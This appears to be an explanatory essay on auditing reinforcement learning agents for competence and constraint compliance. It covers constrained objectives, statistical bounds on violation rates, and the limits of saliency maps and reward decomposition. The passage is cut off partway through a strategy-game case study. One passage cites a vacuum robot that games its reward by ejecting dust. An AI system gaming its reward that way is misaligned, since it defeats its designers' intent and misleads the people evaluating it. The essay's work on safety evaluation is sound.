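# Combining explanation methods to audit a reinforcement learning agent's competence and compliance with constraints

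## What an audit of a learned agent has to establish

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Researchers have built such agents to play games, control robots, drive simulated cars and recommend medical treatment. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour. It is usually encoded in the weights of a neural network, and a person reading those weights can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do, let alone why. An audit is an examination of such an agent that ends in a stated judgement, with evidence, of how good the agent is at its task and how reliably it stays within its constraints.

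### A robot at a fork

Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples from the laboratory to a ward. Its state is the information it can act on at a given moment, which here is its position in the building. Its actions are to move one step in some direction or to wait. Each step earns a reward of −1, and delivery earns +100. Two corridors lead to the ward. The short one takes 10 steps and passes the top of a staircase, where yellow tape marks a strip of floor that the robot must not enter. The long one takes 20 steps and stays clear of the stairs. The floor by the staircase is slippery, and in one run out of 100 the robot slides onto the strip for a single step, slides off again and delivers the samples without losing any time.

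The rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state is its policy, written π. A policy may fix one action per state or give probabilities for several. One run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The return of a trajectory is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

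Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at time $t$, $T$ is the last time step, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the +100 for delivery counts for about 39 at the end of the short corridor and about 14 at the end of the long one, so heavy discounting favours short routes. All the sums below use γ = 1, which is harmless when every run is short. The return is then 90 by the short corridor and 80 by the long one.

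Several explanation tools work on the action value, or Q-value. This is the discounted total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. With the return $G$ from above, the definition in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) comes to:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, G \text{ when the run starts in } s \text{ with action } a \text{ and then follows } \pi \,\big]$$

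The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways a run can unfold, since both the environment and the policy may involve chance. At the fork, Q is 90 for turning into the short corridor and 80 for the long one, so an agent that picks the higher-valued action goes past the stairs. The same paper defines a second Q-value that adds up costs instead of rewards. If each step on the strip has a cost of 1, the cost value at the fork is 0.01 for the short corridor and 0 for the long one.

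### Why the average return settles neither question

Competence is how well the agent achieves its intended task, and under which conditions. Return is evidence of competence only to the extent that the reward reflects that task. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, mention a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected, which lets it clean for longer. Return also depends on the conditions tested. The hospital robot might earn 90 every night in empty corridors but get stuck behind parked beds during the day, and an average over night runs would not include those failures.

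Constraint adherence is how reliably the agent avoids forbidden states or actions, whatever reward it collects. Designers often build the constraint into the reward as a penalty. Suppose the robot loses 200 points whenever it slides onto the forbidden strip. Now 99 in 100 runs through the short corridor return 90 and one returns −110, for an average of 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 110 = 88. The long corridor still returns 80, so an agent that maximises return will take the short one. Over 10,000 deliveries, it will enter the strip about 100 times and still average a higher return than an agent that never enters it.

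A larger penalty would change the choice only if it exceeded 1,000 points (10 points of lost time divided by a 1% chance of a slide). If slides were ten times rarer, the threshold would be 10,000. So the right penalty depends on how often the finished agent slides, which nobody knows before training. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue more generally that a designer has no way to go from a safety requirement to the correct trade-off and check it before running the algorithm. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, while too severe a penalty may keep the agent from learning anything, as with a hospital robot that never leaves the laboratory.

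Sometimes no fixed penalty can replace a constraint. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives the example of minimising cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below a small limit ε. The correct answer is where sin *x* equals ε. If a penalty of *c* · sin *x* replaces the limit, the minimum always falls at one end of the range. When *c* is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. When *c* is above 1, it is at 0, which keeps sin *x* further below the limit than necessary and makes the objective worse.

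Rare failures are easy to miss in testing. A test of 100 runs by the short corridor has a 37% chance of containing no slide. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the general rule that it takes at least 1/ε episodes (complete runs) to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. Their simulated humanoid, which had to stand without falling, fell about once in 110,000 episodes after 300,000 episodes of training. Ten thousand random test episodes would have had roughly a 91% chance of including no falls. The researchers then trained a failure predictor on records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often, and used it to choose the starting positions for tests. They found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier versions' failures, which held in their two domains but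 may not hold elsewhere.

### The constrained problem

The alternative that Ray and colleagues propose as a standard takes safety out of the reward altogether. A self-driving car, the example in OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, earns its reward for getting from A to B as fast as possible, and traffic safety enters as a separate cost with a limit on it. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

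$J_r$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected total cost of a run, and $d$ is a limit that people choose. The usual model of a reinforcement learning task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Adding costs and limits makes it a constrained Markov decision process.

For the robot, let $d$ be 0.005, or one step on the strip in every 200 runs. The best policy then chooses at random at the fork, taking each corridor with probability 0.5, and has an expected return of 85 and an expected cost of exactly 0.005. No fixed penalty makes this policy the only optimal one. Below 1,000 points the short corridor always scores higher, above 1,000 the long one does, and at 1,000 every mixture of the two scores the same.

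Both $J_r$ and $J_c$ refer to the real environment. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) include the true dynamics in the problem as an explicit unknown and require the cost limit to hold in every training episode as well as at the end. An auditor of a finished agent can usually ignore the training episodes but doesn't know the true dynamics either, and so has to estimate $J_c$ from runs or compute it in a model. Ray and colleagues accordingly recommend reporting the final policy's task performance and constraint satisfaction separately. They also ran unconstrained algorithms in their test environments to show that good task performance does not ensure safe behaviour.

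Ray and colleagues themselves address a standing criticism of this approach, which is that people also have to write the cost function and can get it wrong. For example, a cost that counts steps on the yellow strip doesn't count the robot knocking over a visitor. Separating the cost from the reward doesn't solve this problem, but it lets an auditor read and dispute the constraint on its own.

### Expected cost and the chance of any violation

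A limit on expected cost is weaker than it sounds. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it can tolerate violations in every single run, provided the total stays under the threshold. With $d$ = 1, a robot that puts one step on the strip in each delivery complies. For applications where one collision is too many they define a policy as (1 − δ)-safe if

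$$P(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T) \ge 1 - \delta$$

that is, if the whole trajectory stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of any violation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the short proof. The probability that at least one step is unsafe cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, and that sum is the expected number of unsafe steps. So if the expected number is at most 0.01, the chance of any violation is at most 1%. But a 1% chance of violation does not guarantee an expected number of at most 0.01. If the robot's rare slide lasted five steps instead of one, the chance of a violation would still be 1%, but the expected number would be 0.05, and a limit of 0.01 would reject a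 policy that meets the 1% requirement. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method that accepts either kind of limit and tests it on a humanoid robot and a small drone, also states that the two are not equivalent. A requirement that safety hold with probability 1 is stricter than either, and the short corridor fails it however rare the slides are. Wachi and colleagues note that such a strict requirement usually reduces reward.

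An auditor therefore has to ask which limit a "constrained" agent was trained under. It was probably the weaker one, a limit on expected cumulative cost. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists more than twenty works on that limit and four on the probability of any violation.

### The tools and their questions

The evidence for both judgements comes from five families of tools, and each family has its own question.

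- What did the agent do? Trajectory analysis draws conclusions from recorded runs, for instance a count of slides over 10,000 deliveries. A behaviour summary is a short selection of clips or states from such runs, meant to represent the agent's behaviour overall.
- What does it expect to gain? Reward decomposition splits an action value into one part for each source of reward. Under the 200-point penalty, the 88 at the fork becomes 100 for delivery, −10 for time and −2 for slides.
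- Which inputs move its output? A saliency map scores each input by how strongly it affects the network's output in a given state, often by way of a gradient.
- What would change if something were different? A counterfactual test alters an input, an action or the environment (dry the floor, move the tape) and observes the behaviour or the outcome.
- How probable is an event? Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability of, say, a slide in a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings.

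*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain and how. Behaviour summaries explain a policy, while saliency maps and reward decomposition explain a single action. Counterfactual methods explain an action if they alter the state, and a sequence if they alter the course of events. The survey lists model checking only among the neighbouring fields that deserve more attention. It covers 176 works on policies, 90 on actions and 13 on sequences. The shortage of work on sequences is a problem for an audit because a violation is typically the end of a sequence, and the auditor often wants to know which earlier step made it hard to avoid.

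### Local and global, built in and added later

A local explanation covers one decision in one state, while a global explanation covers the agent's behaviour as a whole. A saliency map at the fork is local, so even a good one doesn't show what the robot does on the slippery floor ten seconds later. A summary of the robot's week is global, but ten selected clips can easily include none of the robot sliding.

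A second distinction is when the explanation is created. An intrinsic explanation is part of the agent's design, because the policy itself is a decision tree, a set of rules or an equation that a person can read. A post-hoc explanation is added after training and leaves the network unchanged. One common post-hoc method uses a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the network. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a decision-tree surrogate for an agent in a Mario game. The tree did not match the original agent's performance, and making it deeper raised its reward but made its decision paths long and hard to follow.

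The Mario tree's problem is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the policy computes. An intrinsic explanation is faithful by construction because a person reads the same rule that the agent runs. A surrogate or a saliency map may not be faithful. Faithfulness is also separate from usefulness to a person, and an explanation can have either without the other. A heat map that highlights the staircase would reassure most people even if the robot's network responded to the colour of the tape. Saulières reproduces an altered Ms. Pac-Man screen that one method generated to show when the agent would move left instead of right. The image may match the network's response, but a player can learn very little from it because Ms. Pac-Man is missing.

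Researchers often check neither property. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely in the field, 55 report a user study and 55 compare their explanations with another method's. User studies mostly measure understanding and satisfaction, so even a well-received tool can lack evidence of faithfulness. The auditor therefore has to test for faithfulness on the agent being audited.

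## An air traffic agent that must avoid a no-fly zone

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained an agent to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone, partly because aviation regulators want AI systems to be explainable. In their conclusion, they name three of the tools described above: trajectory analysis, reward decomposition and saliency maps. They judge that the agent reaches its target while respecting the safety constraint. The task is small enough that a reader can check every step of the reasoning behind this judgment, and several of the steps are unsound.

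### The airspace and the rewards

The airspace is a grid of 40 by 40 nautical miles. The aircraft starts at the top centre, at (20, 39), and must reach the bottom centre, at (20, 0). A circular no-fly zone with a radius of 5 miles, centred at (20, 20), lies between them. At each step the agent turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keeps the current heading. An episode ends when the aircraft leaves the grid near the target, enters the no-fly zone, touches the boundary or exceeds 700 steps.

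The agent is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action. It has two hidden layers of 128 units and three outputs, one per action. Judging by the saliency charts, its six inputs are the aircraft's x and y, its distance to the target, its heading, and the x and y of the zone's centre. The reward for each step is the sum of these contributions:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
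| Step towards the target | 0 |
| Step away from the target | −2 |
| Entering the no-fly zone | −200 |
| Touching the boundary | −50 |
| Exit at the target (x = 20) | 200 |
| Exit to the left, x from 16 down to 1 | falls from 160 to 1 |
| Exit to the right, x from 21 up to 40 | falls from 190 to 0 |

The published table evidently misprints the zone penalty as a penalty for touching the boundary. An exit 5 miles left of the target earns 100 but an exit 5 miles right of it earns 150, an asymmetry that is probably accidental.

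The table also shows that this agent gives up little by obeying the constraint. The shortest legal route runs straight to the edge of the circle, follows it briefly and then runs straight to the target. It is 40.3 miles long, against 39 through the middle. Every step brings the aircraft closer to the target, so the detour still earns the full 200, with only a slight delay. Entering the zone brings a penalty of 200 and ends the flight. The hospital robot had to give up reward to stay off the tape, whereas here the route with the highest reward is also safe. A flight that avoids the zone is therefore evidence that the agent learned its task, but it doesn't show what the agent would do if safety meant giving up reward. The reward also doesn't increase with distance from the zone, so a route that clears it by a few yards earns as much as one that clears it by miles.

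### What one clean flight can support

The trajectory evidence is one sample episode, in which the aircraft curves smoothly around the zone and reaches the target. Mehmeti and colleagues infer that the agent complies with the safety constraint, navigates towards its goal and has learned a stable policy. These claims are true of the flight shown, but they don't report how many test flights they ran or how often the agent violated the constraint, so their conclusions about its general behaviour are based on a single flight.

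It is easy to work out how much a sample of one supports. Let *p* be the probability that an episode contains a violation. If episodes are independent, the probability that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, who had small drug trials in mind, obtain the upper limit by asking which *p* would make such a clean record just barely plausible. For 95% confidence, that means setting the probability to 0.05:

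$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For *n* = 300, the exact limit is 0.0099, or about 1%. For *n* = 1, it is 0.95, so one clean flight rules out only violation rates above 95%. A limit this high doesn't mean that the agent is likely to be dangerous.

The bound can become very tight with enough test episodes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of bound to agents that a buyer can query but not inspect, using 10,000 episodes for every agent and test condition. One agent, trained with a limit on safety costs, controlled a simulated walking robot. It never exceeded its safety budget in 10,000 episodes without added noise, which put the upper bound on its violation rate at 0.04%. This is slightly above 3/*n* because the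 researchers divided their permitted error among several test conditions. The agent failed at its task in 0.8% of episodes. A second agent, trained by the same algorithm without the cost limit, failed at the task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

These bounds require independent episodes drawn from the conditions the claim covers, so GS and colleagues drew a new starting state and new noise for each episode and reset the simulator in between. They also found that a result can stop holding when conditions change. One agent's failure rate, counting both task failures and safety violations, rose from 2.9% of episodes to 68% when they added moderate noise to its sensors and actions.

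In the published description of the no-fly-zone task, only the initial heading is random, and it varies between 225 and 315 degrees. If the trained agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, a given heading always produces the same flight, so 300 repeats from one heading provide no more information than a single episode. An auditor can therefore sweep the whole range instead of sampling it. A sweep in steps of a tenth of a degree takes 901 flights and would find any unbroken range of failing headings wider than one step. For the task as published, this would come close to settling whether the agent avoids the no-fly zone, without any explanation of its reasons.

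### What the saliency maps measured

Saliency is supposed to supply those reasons. Mehmeti and colleagues use gradient saliency, which they compute at every step as the derivative of the highest Q-value with respect to each input:

$$S_i(s) = \frac{\partial Q_{\max}(s)}{\partial s_i}, \qquad Q_{\max}(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

where $s_i$ is the *i*-th input. If the derivative for y is 4, then a small change in y changes the highest Q-value at a rate of 4 points per mile. The researchers normalise these numbers and plot their sizes as bars, and they divide the flight into three phases.

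In steps 0–140, the zone's coordinates are substantially salient and the distance to the target becomes more important, which the researchers interpret as the agent balancing safety and progress. In steps 150–200, the saliency of the zone's coordinates peaks as the aircraft passes close to the zone. The researchers interpret this as heightened awareness of the danger. In steps 200–315, the distance to the target dominates, the zone's coordinates become less salient and the aircraft's x-coordinate becomes more so. The researchers conclude that the agent has turned its full attention to the target and is confident in its trajectory.

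This reading is flawed because an agent chooses by comparing Q-values, and the derivative of the highest one shows only how that value changes. Suppose the Q-values are 150 for left, 140 for straight on and 130 for right, and that raising some input by one unit adds 10 to all three. That input has a saliency of 10, yet the agent turns left before and after the change. The measure can also miss an input that matters. If raising another input by one unit lifts "straight on" from 140 to 155 and leaves "left" at 150, that input has a saliency of zero even though it changes the agent's choice to straight on.

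*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example of this false alarm from chess. In one position, the program Stockfish traps two black pieces with a bishop move, and White's queen plays no part in the tactic. Earlier saliency methods that tracked changes in value still marked the queen as important, because White's prospects are much worse without a queen whatever the move. The paper's own method starts by exponentiating all the Q-values and calculating the chosen action's share of the total, which stays the same when every Q-value changes by the same amount.

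For an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, $Q_{\max}$ is the value of the state, meaning the return that the agent expects from there. The three charts therefore show what affects the agent's expected return, which can be quite different from what affects its choice of action. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this difference with a network that separately estimates the value of the state and the advantage of each action over that value. Only the advantages determine which action the agent chooses. In a car-racing game, the saliency map for the value highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The map for the advantages showed very little while the road ahead was empty, and lit up when a car was directly in front.

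Some of the findings make sense as descriptions of value. The exit reward falls by 10 points for each mile off centre near the target, so an accurate value estimate should become sensitive to x as the aircraft approaches the bottom edge, as the final chart shows. The findings don't describe the agent's "confidence", because a derivative contains no information about how certain the agent is.

The heights of the bars are also hard to interpret. A derivative per degree of heading and a derivative per mile of distance are in different units, and the heading bar would be 57 times as tall if the network received radians instead of degrees. Normalisation can also make the zone's bars shrink just because another input's derivative has grown. In addition, the distance to the target is determined by x and y, and on the centre line it equals y. A network could add 5 times the distance to every Q-value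 and subtract 5 times y, which would change nothing on that line but would alter both derivatives by 5. The split of importance between "the target" and "position" therefore depends partly on accidents of training.

The timing doesn't fit this account very well either. The actions change only the heading, so the aircraft presumably flies at constant speed. At step 150 of 315, it would be nearly halfway along its path and about level with the centre of the zone, so it must already be at least 5 miles to one side. Most of the avoidance happened earlier, in the phase that the researchers describe as a balance.

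### An input that never changes

The safety reading rests mainly on the bars for the zone's coordinates, and here the problem is more basic. In the published set-up the zone is always centred on (20, 20), so two of the network's six inputs never change. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the bias. With *d* for the distance to the target, *h* for the heading and $x_c, y_c$ for the zone's centre, the sum is

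$$z = w_1 x + w_2 y + w_3 d + w_4 h + w_5 x_c + w_6 y_c + b$$

With both coordinates fixed at 20, the last three terms add up to $20w_5 + 20w_6 + b$, which is a constant. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) uses the same algebra for image classifiers. It adds a constant to every input and adjusts the first-layer biases to cancel it, which produces a second network with identical predictions. In the air traffic agent, training can't separate the effects of $w_5$ and $w_6$ from that of the bias, because the zone is in the same place on every training flight. The final values of the two weights therefore depend partly on their random starting points.

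The derivatives for these two inputs can still rise and fall during a flight. A toy network shows how. It has two inputs, the aircraft's y and the height *c* of the zone's centre, and two hidden units of the same type as the agent's (ReLU units, which replace a negative sum with zero). The weight *w* on the zone's height can be any number:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; wc - y + 25 - 20w)$$
$$h_2 = \max(0,\; wc - y + 15 - 20w)$$
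$$Q = 100 + h_1 - h_2$$

During training *c* is always 20, so the terms with *w* cancel and leave $h_1 = \max(0, 25 - y)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 15 - y)$. For every *w*, the value is 100 before the aircraft reaches the zone, climbs to 110 as it passes from y = 25 to y = 15, and stays there. But the derivative with respect to *c* is 0 while both units are off, *w* while only the first is on, and *w* − *w* = 0 once both are on.

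| *w* | Q at y = 30, 20, 10 | Size of the derivative for *c* at y = 30, 20, 10 | Where Q climbs if the zone moves up to *c* = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 105, 110 | 0, 0, 0 | from y = 25 to 15, as before |
| 1 | 100, 105, 110 | 0, 1, 0 | from y = 27 to 17, as it should |
| −3 | 100, 105, 110 | 0, 3, 0 | from y = 19 to 9, the wrong way |

All three networks fit the training flights equally well. The third has the strongest saliency for the zone, with a peak exactly where the aircraft is beside the zone, but when the zone moves, the network responds in the wrong direction. Its peak comes from the hidden units, which switch on and off as the aircraft's own position changes. The peak that Mehmeti and colleagues found in steps 150–200 could have the same cause.

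An agent with such a network could still avoid the fixed zone every time, just by learning which values of x and y to stay away from. But it would have learned the location of only that zone. If a controller closed different airspace and entered the new coordinates, they could not count on the aircraft to go around it.

This is all an inference from the published set-up, which describes one zone in one place, and it fails if the researchers varied the zone during training. Moving the zone, giving the network the new coordinates and rerunning the flights would settle the question. The new zone has to lie across the agent's old route, since otherwise the aircraft could avoid it by repeating its old flight. If the agent goes around the new zone from all headings, it has learned to use the coordinates, but if it flies its old curve through the zone, it hasn't. A second run, with new coordinates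 in the input but the zone left where it was, would show whether these inputs affect the flight at all. GS and colleagues include a test of this type in their procedure, with mild and severe changes to the layout of the environment.

### Evidence that would support a verdict of safe behaviour

Trajectory analysis needs at least a sweep of the initial headings that counts zone entries, boundary contacts, timeouts and exits far from the target separately, and records the closest approach to the zone in each flight. A claim that the agent avoids no-fly zones in general also needs flights with the zone in other positions. Testing several positions loosens the bound on the violation rate somewhat. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) gives ln(*M*/0.05)/*n* as a 95% upper limit that holds for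 the probabilities of *M* kinds of event at once when none of them has occurred in *n* trials. If the auditor moved the zone to ten positions and saw no violations in 300 random flights at each, the violation rate would be below about 1.8% at all ten, with 95% confidence.

Reward decomposition would have to be implemented first. The paper's introduction lists it as a planned enhancement, but the results section and conclusion list it as a method used. The paper reports no values for individual reward components, and the network it describes can't produce them because it outputs one value per action, without separate values for each source of reward.

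Another air traffic study, *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), gives an example of such evidence. Its agent flies one aircraft through the routes of others and has one network for reaching the goal and another for safety. In one crowded situation shown in the paper, the goal network favours accelerating to the left, towards the target, the safety network favours turning right, and the agent accelerates straight ahead. A reader can see the conflict and how the agent resolved it. The safety values, 0.135 in a safe state and −0.001 in a dangerous one, rank the two states correctly but are wrong as forecasts, because safety rewards in this task are only ever penalties and an accurate expected total can't be above zero.

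For the no-fly-zone agent, the zone's part of the Q-value would be unusually easy to check. Entering the zone loses 200 points and ends the flight, so without discounting, the zone part divided by −200 is the agent's estimate of its probability of entering. A zone part of −2 means an estimate of 1%, which the auditor can compare with the share of flights that enter. The decomposition would also have to show that turning towards the zone scores lower mainly on the zone part to support the claim that the agent turns away because of the zone. If that turn scores lower mainly on the target part, the agent is avoiding the zone as a side effect of its route.

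Saliency could add to the audit if the researchers retrained the agent with zones in many places. They could then take the Q-value for turning away from the zone, subtract the Q-value for turning towards it, and compute the derivative of this difference with respect to the zone's position. Near the zone, the difference should grow as the zone's centre shifts towards the aircraft. The auditor can check this by moving the zone a mile towards the aircraft, recomputing the Q-values and seeing whether the aircraft turns earlier.

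## A strategy game agent explained by saliency maps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built an agent to play a small strategy game. Unlike the air traffic agent, it had a reward decomposition. They tested on 124 people whether the agent's reward components, saliency maps or both helped them understand it. An agent learns its reward components during training, and some ways of learning them give badly wrong numbers, so this section describes the learning method before the experiment.

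### One value for each kind of reward

Most reward functions are sums, like the hospital robot's points for delivery, time and slides. If $R_c$ is the reward of type *c*, the action value splits in the same way as the reward, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The component $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is an action value that counts only type-*c* rewards. The equation holds only if all the components refer to the same policy.

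*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) proposed this structure for building a complex agent from simple ones. Each subagent learns Q-values for its own reward, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest summed Q-value. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used the same structure for explanation. Its example agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning can strike, with one component for each of eight fruits and one for lightning. A bar chart of the components shows which fruit makes a move attractive and how much lightning risk the move carries.

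The difficulty lies in learning the components. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves its estimate after each step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. With several components, it matters whose "best" this is. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use the action with the highest sum for every component:

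$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$
$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_c + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $r_c$ is the type-*c* reward just received, and α is the learning rate. The researchers proved that every component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy if the values are stored in a table, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks suitably. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but in a grid world small enough to calculate the true values, the components of their network version ended up with almost no error.

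### When each component uses its own best action

An older method updates each component with that component's own best next action. The hospital robot at the fork shows what goes wrong. Suppose the 200-point penalty applies and the robot can also wait for one step, at a cost of 1 point:

| Action at the fork | Delivery | Time | Slides | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 100 | −10 | −2 | 88 |
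| Long corridor | 100 | −20 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, each component using its own best next action | 100 | −11 | 0 | 89 |
| Wait, all components using the shared next action | 100 | −11 | −2 | 87 |

In the third row, the time component is calculated as if the robot will take the short corridor, and the slide component as if it will take the long one. The robot can't take both, but waiting now has the highest value. The same is true after each wait, so the robot never leaves the fork. The slide component also shows zero risk, even though the robot would choose the corridor with the slides once it moved. When both components use the same next action, waiting is worth 87 and the robot sets off.

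The error is always an overestimate, because a sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls states like this fork attractors. In its example, an agent can collect reward $r_1$, collect reward $r_2$, or stay put, and it stays put forever if γ is larger than both $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ and $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in their grid world. An agent trained by the older method stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode at once, and the gold component still included gold that the agent could supposedly fetch first, which the total alone would not have revealed.

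Sarsa, the algorithm that Russell and Zimdars recommend for the subagents, avoids the conflict by using the action that the agent takes next. However, a learning agent takes some random actions to explore, so Sarsa's values describe a policy that includes them, which mattered in the strategy game.

Some methods also decompose values for reasons other than explanation. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, learns a separate Q-value for each reward term so that each part of an action is adjusted using only the terms that part can affect. An auditor could plot these Q-values as bars, but would first need to know which next action their updates used.

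### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

To explain why an agent prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$, Erwig and colleagues subtract the components, $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$. A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$ and a negative one is a reason against it. With many reward types the list becomes long, so they shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation. The later version by Juozapaitis and colleagues has two parts:

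- MSX⁺ is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds *d*, the total size of all the negative differences.
- MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds *v*, the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member. It shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is needed.

If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest total wins.

Suppose the hospital robot compares two routes, and the differences are +30 for earlier delivery, −12 for battery use, −8 for noise and −1 for slides. The negative differences total *d* = 21 in size. The +30 alone exceeds this, so MSX⁺ is {+30}. Removing its only member leaves *v* = 0, which the largest negative difference exceeds in size, so MSX⁻ is {−12}. The explanation is that earlier delivery outweighs battery use. If the +30 were split into two reasons worth +18 and +12, MSX⁺ would include both. Removing the smaller would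 leave *v* = 18, so MSX⁻ would be {−12, −8}.

Both explanations omit slides. But with a penalty of 200 points per slide, a difference of −1 in the safety component means one extra slide in every 200 runs, which is the entire limit in the constrained version of the robot's task. An auditor should therefore always display the safety component, whatever its size. Shortening the explanations otherwise works well. In the fruit game, one positive reason was enough in the vast majority of comparisons. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) still presents these differences and minimal explanations as the metrics for comparing two actions.

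Reward bars can also reveal what drives a competent agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent that landed a simulated rocket safely and consistently. Near the landing pad, its minimal explanations consisted of shaping rewards, which are extra points that designers add to guide learning, here for low speed and closeness to the pad. The crash penalty hardly affected the choices. The researchers warn that the shaping rewards had come to dominate the real objective, but there may be a more harmless explanation. Each comparison between two actions assumes that the agent follows its normal policy afterwards, and a good policy can recover from one poorly chosen engine burn. The expected crash penalty can therefore be almost equal for the two actions even if training has made the policy very good at avoiding crashes.

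### Small safety components and distant dangers

Discounting can also make a safety component small. Take the air traffic agent's penalty of −200 for entering the no-fly zone, and suppose that the zone is 150 steps away and the discount factor is 0.99. If entry is certain, its contribution to the Q-value now is

$$-200 \times 0.99^{150} \approx -44$$

and if the probability of entry is 10%, it is about −4.4. Three steps away from the target, at −2 each, cost about −5.9. A one-in-ten chance of violating the constraint therefore shows up as a shorter bar than three steps in the wrong direction. The bar is also ambiguous, since a 2.2% chance of entering on the very next step would give −4.4 as well.

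A separately learned cost estimate avoids both problems. With a cost of 1 for entering the zone and no discount, the expected total cost is the probability of entry, which is 0.10 in the distant case and 0.022 in the near one. The update has the same form as before, with γ = 1 and the next action the agent's policy would choose. Using the next action with the lowest cost would instead give the risk of the safest continuation, as with the slide component that showed zero at the fork. The estimate is still a learned forecast, and if violations are rare, the training data may contain too few to make it accurate. The auditor therefore has to compare it with violation counts from test runs.

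Two recent systems make decomposed values more informative in other ways. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to answer people's questions about an agent, splits the Q-value by time as well as by component, so a distant penalty appears at its predicted time. Dividing each part by its discount then recovers the undiscounted amount. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) separates the expected amount of each reward feature from its weight in the total. An auditor could then see a large expected amount of something harmful even if its weight is small. The football values describe recorded play, so they don't forecast what would happen if players began to choose actions by those values.

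### The game and the experiment

In Anderson and colleagues' game, the agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each decision it must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harm to itself or its allies. When it destroys something, it moves to a new map but keeps its health. Six networks each estimate one type of reward, and the types cover damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The agent trained for 30,000 games with Sarsa and a discount factor of 0.9.

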